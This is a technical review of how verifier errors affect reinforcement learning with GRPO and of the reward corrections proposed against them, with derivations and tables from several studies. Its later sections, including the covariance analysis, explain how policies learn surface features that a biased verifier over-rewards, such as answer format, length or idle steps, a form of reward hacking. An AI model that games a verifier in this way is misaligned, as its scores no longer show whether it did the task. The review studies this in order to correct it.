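The forward correction leaves the reward unchanged and weights each output's score function by ρ1 − 1 after a rejection and by ρ1 after an acceptance. For a correct output, the average weight is ρ1(ρ1 − 1) + (1 − ρ1)ρ1 = 0. For a wrong output, it is (1 − ρ0)(ρ1 − 1) + ρ0ρ1 = −J. On average, the update directly lowers the probability of wrong outputs only. Because probabilities sum to 1, this raises the total probability of correct outputs, and the average update is again J times the clean gradient.

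Cai and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the forward correction: it never divides by a small J, and it needs an estimate of ρ1 only. But the two weights are just the observed reward minus a constant:

weight = r̃ − (1 − ρ1)

The forward correction gives an accepted answer a reward of 1 − (1 − ρ1) = ρ1 and a rejected answer a reward of ρ1 − 1. This is the uncorrected reward minus a fixed baseline of 1 − ρ1. A fixed baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, so the average direction does not depend on ρ1. The baseline equals the acceptance rate of a model that is always right, whereas GRPO uses the current model's acceptance rate.

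Cai and colleagues subtract no further baseline by default in their GRPO recipe for the forward correction, because subtracting the group mean would reduce the method to ordinary training on noisy rewards. They divide by a fixed scale, which can be J if both rates are known, 1 − ρ1 if false positives are rare, or simply 1.

The table compares the advantages for a group of four, with ρ0 = 0.1, ρ1 = 0.2 and a scale of 1.

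| Method | One accepted: the accepted output | One accepted: each rejected output | None accepted: each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, observed reward | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| GRPO, surrogate reward | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Observed reward, leave-one-out baseline, no division | 1 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Backward correction | 1.43 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

When the verifier rejects every output in a group, GRPO skips the group, but the forward correction pushes all four outputs down. These pushes cancel on average, but they add noise. When the verifier accepts 20% of outputs, the mean squared advantage is 0.52 with a fixed baseline of 0.8 and 0.16 with a baseline equal to the acceptance rate. The fixed baseline avoids the division by J but can be noisier on hard prompts.

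### Results with simulated and real verifier errors

Cai and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for one pass over DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. They sampled eight outputs per prompt and kept a small KL penalty (β = 0.001). They tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, drawing 16 samples per problem and averaging over five random seeds. They report pass@1, the chance that a single output is correct, and pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight is correct.

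In the first experiment, clean verdicts were flipped at random with ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2. These errors lowered the scores of uncorrected GRPO. Both corrections recovered most of the lost performance, and their average scores across six benchmarks were close to the average from training on clean rewards.

Uncorrected training also made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct worse outside mathematics. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge science questions fell from 73.9% before training to 43.9%, compared with 74.2% after training with the forward correction. On GPQA, which has four-option, graduate-level questions, the uncorrected model's accuracy fell from 28.4% to 19.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. With J = 0.7, the average gradient is 30% shorter than the clean one but points in the same direction, which should not do this much harm.

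To test the effect of wrong estimates, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with estimates of ρ0 from 0 to 0.2 and of ρ1 from 0.1 to 0.3, while the true rates stayed at 0.1 and 0.2. The backward correction still performed well when the estimates were too low but got worse when they were too high. The forward correction barely changed. This follows from the algebra, because changing the estimates only shifts the forward correction's constant baseline between 0.9 and 0.7. In the backward correction, the same range of estimates changes the multiplier 1/J between 1.25 and 1.67.

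The real-verifier experiment used a rule-based checker that extracts the final answer and tests whether it matches the reference. The judge arm instead took its rewards from a judging model. In the appeals arm, a small judging model, TinyV, rechecked a random sample of the checker's rejections and overturned some. The last arm also used these appeals to estimate ρ1 for the forward correction. The table gives average pass@1 in percent.

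| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Judge | Appeals | Appeals with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The corrected runs beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points and appeals alone by 2.0 to 3.8. The reported standard deviations or errors on these averages are mostly between 0.4 and 1.3 points. On pass@8, the corrected run led for the distilled DeepSeek model (69.1% against 66.2%) and the 7B model (54.6% against 53.3%), but trailed the plain checker slightly for the 1.5B Qwen model and the Llama model.

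The judge's poor results fit the gradient identity. Among 500 outputs of the untrained 7B model on the MATH500 benchmark, the judge accepted 168 wrong ones and rejected 81 correct ones. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong outputs and rejected 52 correct ones. The 7B model solves about half of these problems, so the judge accepted roughly 70% of the wrong answers and rejected roughly 30% of the correct ones. Its J was therefore close to zero, and its rewards carried almost no information about correctness. Training with the judge raised the 7B model's average by 4.4 points, compared with 15.9 for the checker.

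Appeals are meant to recover wrongly rejected answers, but without the correction they did worse than the plain checker for three of the four models. This may be because a judge that accepts many wrong answers can add false positives when it overturns rejections.

Cai and colleagues also tested the corrections when error rates were not constant, which breaks their assumption. The false positive rate stayed at 0.2, but the false negative rate was 0.05 for answers in low-risk formats and 0.45 for answers in high-risk ones, such as those without a boxed final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% after training with the backward correction and 31.9% after training with the forward correction.

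This experiment has the largest gain, but that gain is the hardest to attribute to correcting the reward. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.95 or 0.55, depending on their format, and wrong answers received 0.2. The observed reward favoured correct answers in every format, yet training on it made the model worse.

### What could explain the gains

The gradient identity implies that a correction with constant rates only changes the size of the average update. Egashira and colleagues call the method "effectively a change in learning rate". That description is exact for the backward correction with plain gradient descent.

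But Cai and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so multiplying every gradient by a constant leaves the updates almost unchanged. Their KL coefficient was only 0.001, so the balance between reward and penalty also changes little. A different learning rate is therefore a weak explanation for their results. The remaining candidates are the other changes to GRPO that came with the corrections.

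One of these changes is removing group standardization. Suppose a model gets all eight outputs for a hard prompt wrong. With ρ0 = 0.1, the verifier accepts at least one of them in 57% of such groups. Training on clean rewards would skip these groups, but standard GRPO makes a full-size update. If the verifier accepts exactly one output, that output gets an advantage of 2.65 and each rejected one gets −0.38.

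Standardization makes the squared advantages in any group of eight with mixed verdicts sum to 8, so every such group has the same total weight. Under the backward correction, the sum is 2.3 for a group with one acceptance and 5.3 for an evenly split group, so prompts on which a lone false acceptance is likely have less influence than under standardization. The uncorrected reward with the same leave-one-out baseline would give the same ratio between the two sums, because J scales all groups equally.

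The fixed baseline of the forward correction is another change, and it interacts with the length of the output. The GRPO implementation divides each output's score function by its number of tokens, |y|. After this division the score function no longer averages to zero. Its average is the gradient of the average of 1/|y|, so subtracting a fixed baseline b adds

−b · ∇ (average of 1/|y|)

to the update. This term makes outputs longer, and its effect grows with b. Whenever 1 − ρ1 is above the model's acceptance rate, the forward correction pushes harder towards long answers than GRPO does with its group mean. Longer reasoning could improve scores in mathematics for reasons unrelated to verifier errors. Cai and colleagues list length normalization among the features that make the choice of baseline matter in practice, along with clipping and the KL penalty.

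A control run could separate these explanations. For the backward correction, the control would train on the uncorrected reward with the same leave-one-out baseline and fixed scale, so the two runs would differ only by the factor 1/J. For the forward correction, the control would use a fixed baseline chosen without regard to ρ1. The reported comparisons include neither run. The team shows that its corrections change the standard deviation of the advantages and the size of the gradient during training, but a plain change of scale would do that too. The results are evidence for the modified recipe as a whole, but they don't show that estimating error rates contributed anything.

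### A correction for GRPO's scale

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (ICML 2026) proves the same identity for Dr. GRPO. For standard GRPO, the factor on a prompt is J·σ/σ̃, where σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the clean and observed rewards. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, then σ² = p(1 − p) and σ̃² = μ(1 − μ), where μ = ρ0 + J·p is the acceptance rate.

With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, this factor is 0.70 for a prompt the model gets right half the time and 0.45 for one it gets right 5% of the time. Random errors reduce the influence of hard prompts relative to medium ones, even though the direction for each prompt is still correct. A correction could repair this imbalance.

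The proposed method differs between the two algorithms. For Dr. GRPO, it replaces the observed reward with the surrogate and subtracts the group mean. For GRPO, it also replaces the standard deviation with √Z, where

Z = variance of r̂ − [ r̄·ρ1(1 − ρ1) + (1 − r̄)·ρ0(1 − ρ0) ] / J²

and r̄ is the group's mean surrogate reward. The subtracted part is the variance that verifier errors add, so Z estimates the variance of the clean rewards. In a small group the estimate can be negative, and the method then uses a small positive constant instead.

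For a group of four at the same error rates, the formula gives these advantages. The uncorrected advantages use the standard deviation that divides by G − 1, to match the definition of Z.

| Accepted outputs in the group | Uncorrected: accepted, rejected | With √Z: accepted, rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1.50, −0.50 | 1.97, −0.66 | 1.31 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.87, −0.87 | 1.11, −1.11 | 1.28 |
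| 3 of 4 | 0.50, −1.50 | 0.81, −2.43 | 1.62 |

The method multiplies all advantages within a group by the same positive number, so it can change how much each prompt counts but not which outputs the update favours.

The researchers estimated the error rates on a held-out set of reference answers, half of which they had deliberately corrupted. They used one pair of rates for all prompts, so the Dr. GRPO version multiplies every advantage by the same 1/J throughout training. The table shows its results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with simulated errors. Accuracies are in percent.

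| ρ0, ρ1 | 1/J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15 | 1.25 | 71.11 | 71.78 | 60.11 | 70.55 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 1.43 | 69.40 | 71.17 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 2 | 65.92 | 70.58 | 52.99 | 68.51 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 3.33 | 62.21 | 68.31 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 10 | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |
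| None | 1 | 74.33 | – | 65.69 | – |

The correction helped in every row. It also helped in all six comparisons on MATH, a harder benchmark, where it raised Qwen3-4B from 24.87% to 31.58% at ρ0 = 0.3 and ρ1 = 0.4. The gain is probably real because it is so consistent, but it could also occur if the noisy runs took steps that were too short or if the KL penalty constrained them too strongly. Raising the learning rate or lowering the penalty would test this, but the main experiments do not include either test.

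Llama-3.2-1B trained with the correction beat the same model trained on clean rewards by 3 to 5 points at the three lightest noise levels. This is surprising because the corrected update has the same average as the clean one but more variance, and its rewards contain less information. The paper suggests that the correction acts as a form of regularization, but chance differences between runs could also explain the result.

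The GRPO experiments happen to show how large these differences can be. One arm used the surrogate but kept ordinary group standardization. The paper itself states that standardization cancels the correction, so this arm computes the same advantages as uncorrected GRPO, and any gap between the two comes from chance or implementation details. The table gives Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K in percent. In the last two rows, the rewards are thresholded scores from reward models, which are networks trained to score answers.

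| Source of the reward | Uncorrected GRPO | Surrogate, ordinary standardization | Surrogate with √Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated errors, ρ0 = 0.2, ρ1 = 0.1 | 75.73 | 75.44 | 77.88 |
| Reward model Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.47 | 72.82 | 79.12 |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM | 72.37 | 73.13 | 75.18 |

With the Llama reward model, GRPO with only the mean corrected scores 3.65 points lower than uncorrected GRPO. The paper takes this drop as a sign that correcting the mean alone does harm, but the formula makes the two methods equivalent. The √Z version improves on uncorrected GRPO by 2.2 to 2.8 points, which is less than that drop, and the tables give no error bars.

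With Dr. GRPO and the same two reward models, the correction added 2.3 points for Qwen3-0.6B in both cases and 4.5 and 6.7 points for Llama-3.2-1B. The abstract of *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics under realistic conditions and up to 1.5 points in code. The code result comes from APPS, a set of programming problems, and a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong solutions and rejected 23% of correct ones. This reward model's J is about 0.24, so the correction multiplied every advantage by about 4.2. The correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 9.01% to 10.50%, but Llama-3.2-1B only from 8.55% to 8.68%.

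These are small models. The largest one in this study has 4 billion parameters, and the largest that Cai and colleagues trained has 7 billion.

### When a correction changes the direction

The identity assumes a binary reward, constant error rates, a single verdict per output and no other term in the objective. If any of these conditions fails, the average uncorrected update can point in a different direction from the clean one. In the table, g is the clean gradient, ∇P(·) is the gradient of the probability of an event, and k is the gradient of the KL divergence.

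| Condition | Average uncorrected update | What a correction must know |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more reward levels | sum over levels j of (average observed reward at j) × ∇P(R* = j) | The full confusion matrix |
| Rates differ by prompt x | average over prompts of J(x) · g(x) | J for each prompt or type of prompt |
| Rates differ by a visible property f of the output | sum over f of (1 − ρ1(f)) ∇P(correct, f) + ρ0(f) ∇P(wrong, f) | The property and the rates for each value |
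| A reward for each of several steps | J · g + ρ0 · ∇(average number of steps) | ρ0 |
| Fixed KL penalty with coefficient β | J · g − β · k | J |

With three or more reward levels, a higher clean reward does not always mean a higher average observed reward, as in the earlier example of a judge that overrates half-right solutions.

Differences in verifier error rates between prompts matter when the same parameter change helps one prompt and hurts another. Suppose the clean reward's gradient with respect to one parameter is +1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, for a total of +0.5. If J is 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B, the uncorrected gradient is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, and training moves the parameter the wrong way. Dividing each prompt's reward by its own J restores the total of +0.5. A single global pair of error rates, as in both papers' main methods, cannot make this correction. *Noise-corrected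 GRPO* allows the rates to depend on the prompt in its analysis but leaves estimating them to future work.

When the verifier's error rates depend on a visible feature of the output, the model also learns to produce the features that earn higher rewards on average. In the format experiment, a correct answer earns 0.4 more on average in a low-risk format than in a high-risk one. This preference does little harm, because both averages are above the 0.2 for wrong answers. It is likely to do harm when some kind of wrong output earns more on average than ordinary correct ones. Cai and colleagues express the remaining bias, which their corrections don't remove, as a covariance between the verifier's errors and the score function.

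When every step gets a reward, false positives favour longer solutions, much as they rewarded idle steps in the Atari games. The backward correction removes this preference by subtracting ρ0 from every step's reward. The forward correction, which Cai and colleagues also describe for step rewards, has an average weight of 0 for a correct step and −J for a wrong one, so without a further baseline it penalizes mistakes and gives no credit for correct steps. With J = 0.7, a ten-step solution with nine correct steps has a clean total of 9 but an average forward total of −0.7. A five-step solution without mistakes has a clean total of 5 and an average forward total of 0. The two corrections therefore rank these solutions in opposite orders.

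The KL penalty matters because verifier errors shrink the reward gradient but not the penalty. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that, with a fixed β, GRPO settles at a lower accuracy with noisy rewards than with clean ones, although still above the reference model's. Without group standardization, the policy that maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β) with clean rewards and by e^(J/β) with noisy ones.

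If the reference model is right 10% of the time and β = 0.5, the best policy is right 45% of the time with clean rewards and 31% with noisy rewards at J = 0.7. At β = 0.001, the exponents are 1,000 and 700, so the penalty barely limits either policy. When the penalty does matter, replacing β with J·β restores the clean optimum exactly, without changing the reward.

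## How random errors slow learning

When verifier errors are random and J is positive, the average update still favours correct answers, so the errors mainly slow training. Rad and colleagues calculate the slowdown for GRPO on a single prompt. It depends on which kind of error the verifier makes and how often the model already answers correctly.

### The gap between correct and wrong outputs

Let w be the probability that the model answers a prompt wrongly. As before, μ = ρ0 + J(1 − w) is the acceptance rate and σ̃ = √(μ(1 − μ)) is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. A large group's mean and standard deviation are close to these values, so an accepted output has an advantage of about (1 − μ)/σ̃ and a rejected one about −μ/σ̃.

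Averaged over the verifier's verdicts, the advantages are

correct output: (1 − ρ1 − μ)/σ̃ = J·w/σ̃

wrong output: (ρ0 − μ)/σ̃ = −J(1 − w)/σ̃

The difference between them is J/σ̃. J is the same for every prompt, but σ̃ depends on how often the model is right.

### An equation for the share of wrong outputs

Suppose one logit controls w. The score function is 1 − w for a wrong output and −w for a correct one, so the average update to the logit is −w(1 − w)·J/σ̃. A small change in the logit changes w by w(1 − w) times as much. If t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, then

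dw/dt = −(J/σ̃) · w²(1 − w)²

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the outcome:

- If J is positive, w falls towards 0 and the model learns.
- If J is zero, w does not change on average.
- If J is negative, w rises towards 1 and the model unlearns what it knew.

With a perfect verifier, σ̃ is √(w(1 − w)) and the learning speed is [w(1 − w)]^1.5. Learning is fastest when the model is right half the time, and about 12 times slower when it is right 5% of the time. False positives shift the peak towards easier prompts, and false negatives towards harder ones.

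Real models can give many correct and wrong answers. Rad and colleagues group them into recurring ways of reasoning, which adds a positive factor to the equation but leaves the role of J unchanged. When J is positive, the correct solution that was most likely at the start gradually replaces the other correct ones. Probability spreads more evenly across the wrong answers, which slows their decline.

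Rad and colleagues summarize the result as "rate, not fate", meaning that for any positive J, training ends where it would have with a perfect verifier. They estimate that training takes roughly twice as long at J = 0.5. With equal error rates (ρ0 = ρ1 = 0.25), their equation gives a factor of two only for prompts the model gets right half the time. For a prompt it gets right 5% of the time, learning is about four times slower than with a perfect verifier.

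The equation assumes large groups, small updates, constant error rates and prompts that do not affect one another. It also assumes the model sometimes answers correctly. If w is 1, the right-hand side is zero for any verifier, because training has no correct output to reinforce.

### False positives on hard prompts, false negatives on easy ones

A verifier with a false positive rate ρ0 of 0.2 and no false negatives has J = 0.8, and so does one with a false negative rate ρ1 of 0.2 and no false positives. The table shows the advantage gap for each.

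| Wrong outputs | Perfect verifier | ρ0 = 0.2, ρ1 = 0 | ρ0 = 0, ρ1 = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.87 | 4.08 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 5% | 4.59 | 4.08 | 1.87 |

When 95% of outputs are wrong, a 20% false positive rate raises the acceptance rate from 5% to 24%, and about four in five accepted outputs are wrong. The standard deviation of the reward nearly doubles, from 0.218 to 0.427, so dividing by it shrinks the advantage of a correct solution. A 20% false negative rate lowers the acceptance rate only from 5% to 4% and slightly reduces the standard deviation, which offsets about half of the loss in J.

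When 5% of outputs are wrong, false negatives are equally harmful. The verifier rejects 24% of outputs instead of 5%, and most of the outputs it rejects are correct.

Integrating the equation gives the total training time. Reducing the share of wrong answers to a prompt from 95% to 50% takes 72% longer with the false positives than with a perfect verifier, and 15% longer with the false negatives. From 50% to 5%, the false positives add 15% and the false negatives add 72%. Over the full range, either error adds 44%. False positives therefore cause more delay for a model that starts with hard problems and never masters them, while false negatives cause more delay for a model improving a skill it already has.

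The difference is larger on prompts that the model almost never solves. When one output in a thousand is correct at the start, reaching 50% takes about eight times as long with a 20% false positive rate, but only about 12% longer with a 20% false negative rate.

Part of this asymmetry comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO skips that step, and its average gap is J = 0.8 in both cases. But false positives on hard prompts still make individual rewards vary more, so each update points less reliably in the right direction.

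Small groups weaken the asymmetry because a lone accepted output in a group of eight cannot have an advantage above 2.65, however rare correct answers are. For a finite group, the gap is J times the average group standard deviation, divided by σ̃². With eight outputs per prompt, 95% of them wrong on average, the gap is 2.47 with a perfect verifier, 1.63 with the false positives and 2.00 with the false negatives.

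### The last remaining errors

False negatives also change how quickly the last errors disappear. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, a nearly perfect model gets almost no rejections. The standard deviation then approaches zero, and the rare rejected output, which is certainly wrong, has a very large negative advantage. Rad and colleagues show that w eventually falls in proportion to 1/t².

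If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, the standard deviation stays near √(ρ1(1 − ρ1)), and errors are hard to distinguish from false rejections. The share of wrong outputs then falls only in proportion to 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth requires increasing total training to about 3.2 times its current length without false rejections, and to ten times with them.

### The code-generation experiment

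Rad and colleagues tested the role of J by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems. They used unit tests as the reference for correctness and randomly flipped the verdicts on individual outputs. They trained with groups of eight outputs and no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times, with two passes over the data (1,410 updates) per run.

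The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The last two columns of the table compare the measured gain with the speed the equation predicts for groups of eight at that starting accuracy, each as a percentage of its value with a perfect verifier.

| ρ0 | ρ1 | J | Solved after training | Change in points | Measured gain | Predicted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
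| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 73% | 61% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 40% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 23% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 8% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 | −158% | −8% |

For the rows with J of zero or more, the prediction is close, considering that it treats every problem as equally hard. The two verifiers with J = 0.3 are also in the predicted order, with false positives doing more harm, but they differ by only 1.4 points, or about eight validation problems.

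Rad and colleagues attribute this difference to the late-time rates, but those rates imply the opposite, because the verifier without false negatives should have the faster decline. The rates also describe prompts that the model has nearly mastered, but this model still failed on about four problems in five. The advantage gap at the start of training is a better explanation.

The equation predicts a decline at J = −0.1, but a much slower one than the observed collapse. It implies that a prompt at the average pass rate would need more than a thousand times as many updates to fall to 0.16% as it would need to rise to 20.8% with a perfect verifier, so something else probably contributed. Rad and colleagues note that a deteriorating model may write longer answers that exceed the length limit. Their software gives these answers a reward of zero, which may add false negatives and lower J further.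 Prompts also share parameters, so an update that discourages working code on one problem can make the model worse at others.

The experiment supports the claims about the role of J's sign and the order of the learning speeds. It can't show that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy, because no run with positive J had levelled off. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about this.

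### Flipping the reward for a whole question

An earlier result suggested that even very noisy rewards do little harm. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the reward with a fixed probability. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with 40% of rewards flipped, but training collapsed when 50% were flipped.

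A 40% flip rate means ρ0 = ρ1 = 0.4 and J = 0.2, so the result agrees with the theory that any positive J is enough. But Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for all four of the model's answers to a question together, so on any single question the verifier was either right about all four or wrong about all four.

The average update is still 0.2 times the clean one, because 60% of questions push the model in the right direction and 40% in the wrong one. Each batch held 128 questions, so if they all count equally, questions with flipped rewards outnumber the others in only about 1% of batches.

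In GRPO, flipping the rewards of all outputs to a question together would be milder than flipping each output's reward separately. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses its advantages but leaves its standard deviation unchanged. In large groups with 5% of outputs correct, the average advantage gap between correct and wrong outputs at a 40% flip rate is 0.92 with flips by question and 0.41 with flips by output. Lv and colleagues argue that flips by output would only make rewards sparser and slow convergence, but they did not test this. They consider correct answers that lose their reward but overlook wrong answers that gain one.

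They also used PPO, whose baseline is a predicted reward rather than the group mean. Suppose the model gets a hard question wrong four times and a flipped reward gives all four answers a 1. That is probably above the predicted reward, so PPO reinforces the wrong answers. In GRPO, each reward would equal the group mean, so the question would have no effect.

This may help explain why Llama-3.1-8B did so much worse than the Qwen models. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero at a 30% flip rate, even though J is 0.4 there and the theory predicts learning. The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B still learned at 40%, although more slowly than the 7B model. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) supports this explanation with evidence from related models, where further pretraining on mathematical text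 made Llama respond to reinforcement learning more like Qwen. In the equation, a model that is rarely right starts near w = 1, where the average push towards correct answers is weakest and random movement matters most.

The Qwen result is also weaker evidence about verifiers than it looks. Lv and colleagues trained another copy of the 7B model without checking any answers, rewarding it for phrases such as "First I need to". Its accuracy peaked at 70.21%, only 1.8 points below the run with 40% of rewards flipped. Most of the rise from 5% therefore did not depend on information about correctness. The comparison also uses each run's peak, which can hide later instability, and accuracy in the run rewarded for phrases declined after its peak.

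The team then replaced the flips with trained reward models on open-ended questions. Training with an 85%-accurate reward model gave a net win rate of only 4 points over training with a 75%-accurate one, but 25 points over training with a 65%-accurate one. A reward model's mistakes depend on the text it scores, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of random errors.

### Adding outputs on GSM8K

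In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether more computation can make up for a worse verifier. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K using GRPO, and flipped the reward for each output independently. They varied both error rates from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, and sampled 8, 16 or 32 outputs per prompt. They ran each of the 108 resulting settings once per model, for one epoch.

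More outputs improved accuracy at every noise level, but the models trained with noisy verifiers remained behind. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that computation cannot replace verifier quality and that false negatives do more damage than false positives. To support the second claim, they fit a formula to the results with squared terms for the error rates and a separate term for the number of outputs. The table shows the formula's estimates of the change in final accuracy relative to a perfect verifier, in percentage points.

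| ρ0 | ρ1 | 1.5B model | 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | +8.5 | −6.1 |
| 0 | 0.3 | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.4 | −16.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −42.1 | −47.0 |

For the 1.5B model, the two error types have nearly the same effect, and accuracy depends almost entirely on the sum of their rates, 1 − J. For the weaker 0.5B model, false positives reduce accuracy about three times as much as false negatives, the opposite of the paper's claim. This pattern matches the prediction from the advantage gap, since the smaller model gets fewer answers right.

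The apparent benefit of a 30% error rate is probably an artefact of the quadratic fit. If accuracy stays roughly level under mild noise and then drops steeply as J approaches zero, a quadratic curve fitted to it will bulge upwards in between. Mitsuhashi and colleagues advise caution about the best point on their fitted surface because they ran each setting only once.

The formula also can't show whether extra outputs close the gap between clean and noisy training, because it keeps that gap constant. It adds 3.4 points per doubling of outputs for the 1.5B model and 6.2 for the 0.5B model, whatever the error rates.

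Another experiment with equal error rates used a wider range of outputs per prompt, from 4 to 64. For the 1.5B model, a verifier with 30% errors and 64 outputs beat a perfect verifier with 4. For the 0.5B model, the same was true even with 40% errors. More computation can therefore compensate for a noisy verifier, but the noisy runs in these comparisons used 16 times as many outputs per prompt as the clean ones.

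### A finite budget and an infinite limit

Training approaches the limit in Rad and colleagues' theory through more updates, whereas Mitsuhashi and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed and sampled more outputs for each one. GSM8K has roughly 7,500 training problems, so one epoch in batches of 32 is about 230 updates, and the learning rate was still rising during the first 50. Sampling more outputs per prompt brings each run closer to its average path, but noisy rewards make progress along that path slower. The equation therefore predicts that noisy runs will still be behind clean ones after 230 updates, even with unlimited outputs per prompt.

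On hard prompts, sampling more outputs can widen the difference between a perfect verifier and a noisy one. When 95% of outputs are wrong, going from groups of eight to very large groups raises the advantage gap from 2.47 to 4.59 with a perfect verifier, but only from 1.63 to 1.87 with a 20% false positive rate.

The equation describes plain gradient steps, but Mitsuhashi and colleagues used AdamW, which largely cancels a uniform slowdown. Larger groups could therefore close more of the gap in practice than the equation suggests.

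There is some evidence against the theory. Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one epoch because, in preliminary runs, the training reward had levelled off well before the end at every noise level. If accuracy had also stopped improving, noise would be lowering final accuracy as well as slowing learning. But a noisy reward curve can look flat while the model is still learning. At ρ0 = ρ1 = 0.4, a five-point gain in accuracy raises the observed reward by only one point, and an error rate that falls as 1/t improves more slowly over time.

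Random errors can also leave a permanent gap in accuracy. Updates computed from a finite group fluctuate around the average path, and Rad and colleagues find that the size of these fluctuations is proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G. The fluctuations persist if the learning rate is constant, and when J is small they can outweigh the weak average update on prompts that are nearly solved. The KL penalty can also lower final accuracy when J is small, but its coefficient of 0.01 on GSM8K is probably too low for that.

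A longer experiment could separate these explanations. It would train clean and noisy runs for many times more updates, with several random seeds and new reward flips each time a problem returns, and measure accuracy on held-out problems with the exact checker. If noise only slows learning, the noisy runs will eventually match the clean ones. If they level off lower, the next step is to reduce the learning rate. A rise in accuracy would then mean that random fluctuations had limited it, while a flat curve would be evidence that noise does more than slow learning.

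## How systematic errors change what is learned

Random errors shrink the average update without changing its direction, but only if the verifier's error rate depends solely on whether the output is correct. If the error rate also depends on the output's format, wording or content, the average update gains an extra term that can point in any direction.

### The covariance term

Let a(y) be the probability that the verifier accepts output y. For any verifier, this probability splits into three parts:

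a(y) = ρ0 + J·R* + e(y)

Here ρ0 and J are averages over the model's current outputs, and e(y) is the difference between y's chance of acceptance and the average for equally correct outputs. Substituting this into the policy gradient gives

average uncorrected update = J × clean gradient + average of [ e(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

If errors are random, e(y) is zero for every output and the last term vanishes. Otherwise the last term is a covariance, and it is large when the outputs that the verifier scores too high share a feature that the model can produce more often. The corrections of Cai and colleagues do not remove this bias.

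Correcting the reward with constant error rates only shifts or rescales it, so the covariance term stays the same size relative to the useful term.

Suppose a model answers every question correctly but writes the final answer in one of two styles. The verifier accepts 95% of answers in a box and 55% of answers in running text, the rates that Cai and colleagues used in their format experiment. If a single logit controls the share p of boxed answers, the average update to it is

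0.95 · p(1 − p) − 0.55 · (1 − p)p = 0.4 · p(1 − p)

With clean rewards the update would be zero, because answers in both styles are correct. The whole update is therefore the covariance term, which pushes the model towards boxes until it always uses them. At p = 0.5 the update is 0.1. The backward correction, with ρ0 = 0.2 and the average ρ1 of 0.25, divides the update by 0.55 and raises it to 0.18. This strengthens the preference for boxes, which the correction should remove.

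The preference can also cause training to discourage some correct answers. Suppose 40% of outputs are correct and boxed, 20% are correct in running text, and 40% are wrong, and the verifier accepts 20% of the wrong ones. The average reward is then 0.57. Correct answers in running text earn only 0.55 on average, so training makes them less likely.

Using separate error rates for each style fixes this. With ρ0 = 0.2, J is 0.75 for boxed answers and 0.35 for running text. The surrogate reward for a boxed answer is 1.07 after an acceptance and −0.27 after a rejection, and for running text it is 2.29 and −0.57. In both styles, the average reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Group standardization doesn't cancel this correction, because the correction rescales the two styles differently within the same group. However, the correction adds noise, and the reward for correct answers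 in running text has about 24 times the variance of the reward for correct boxed answers.

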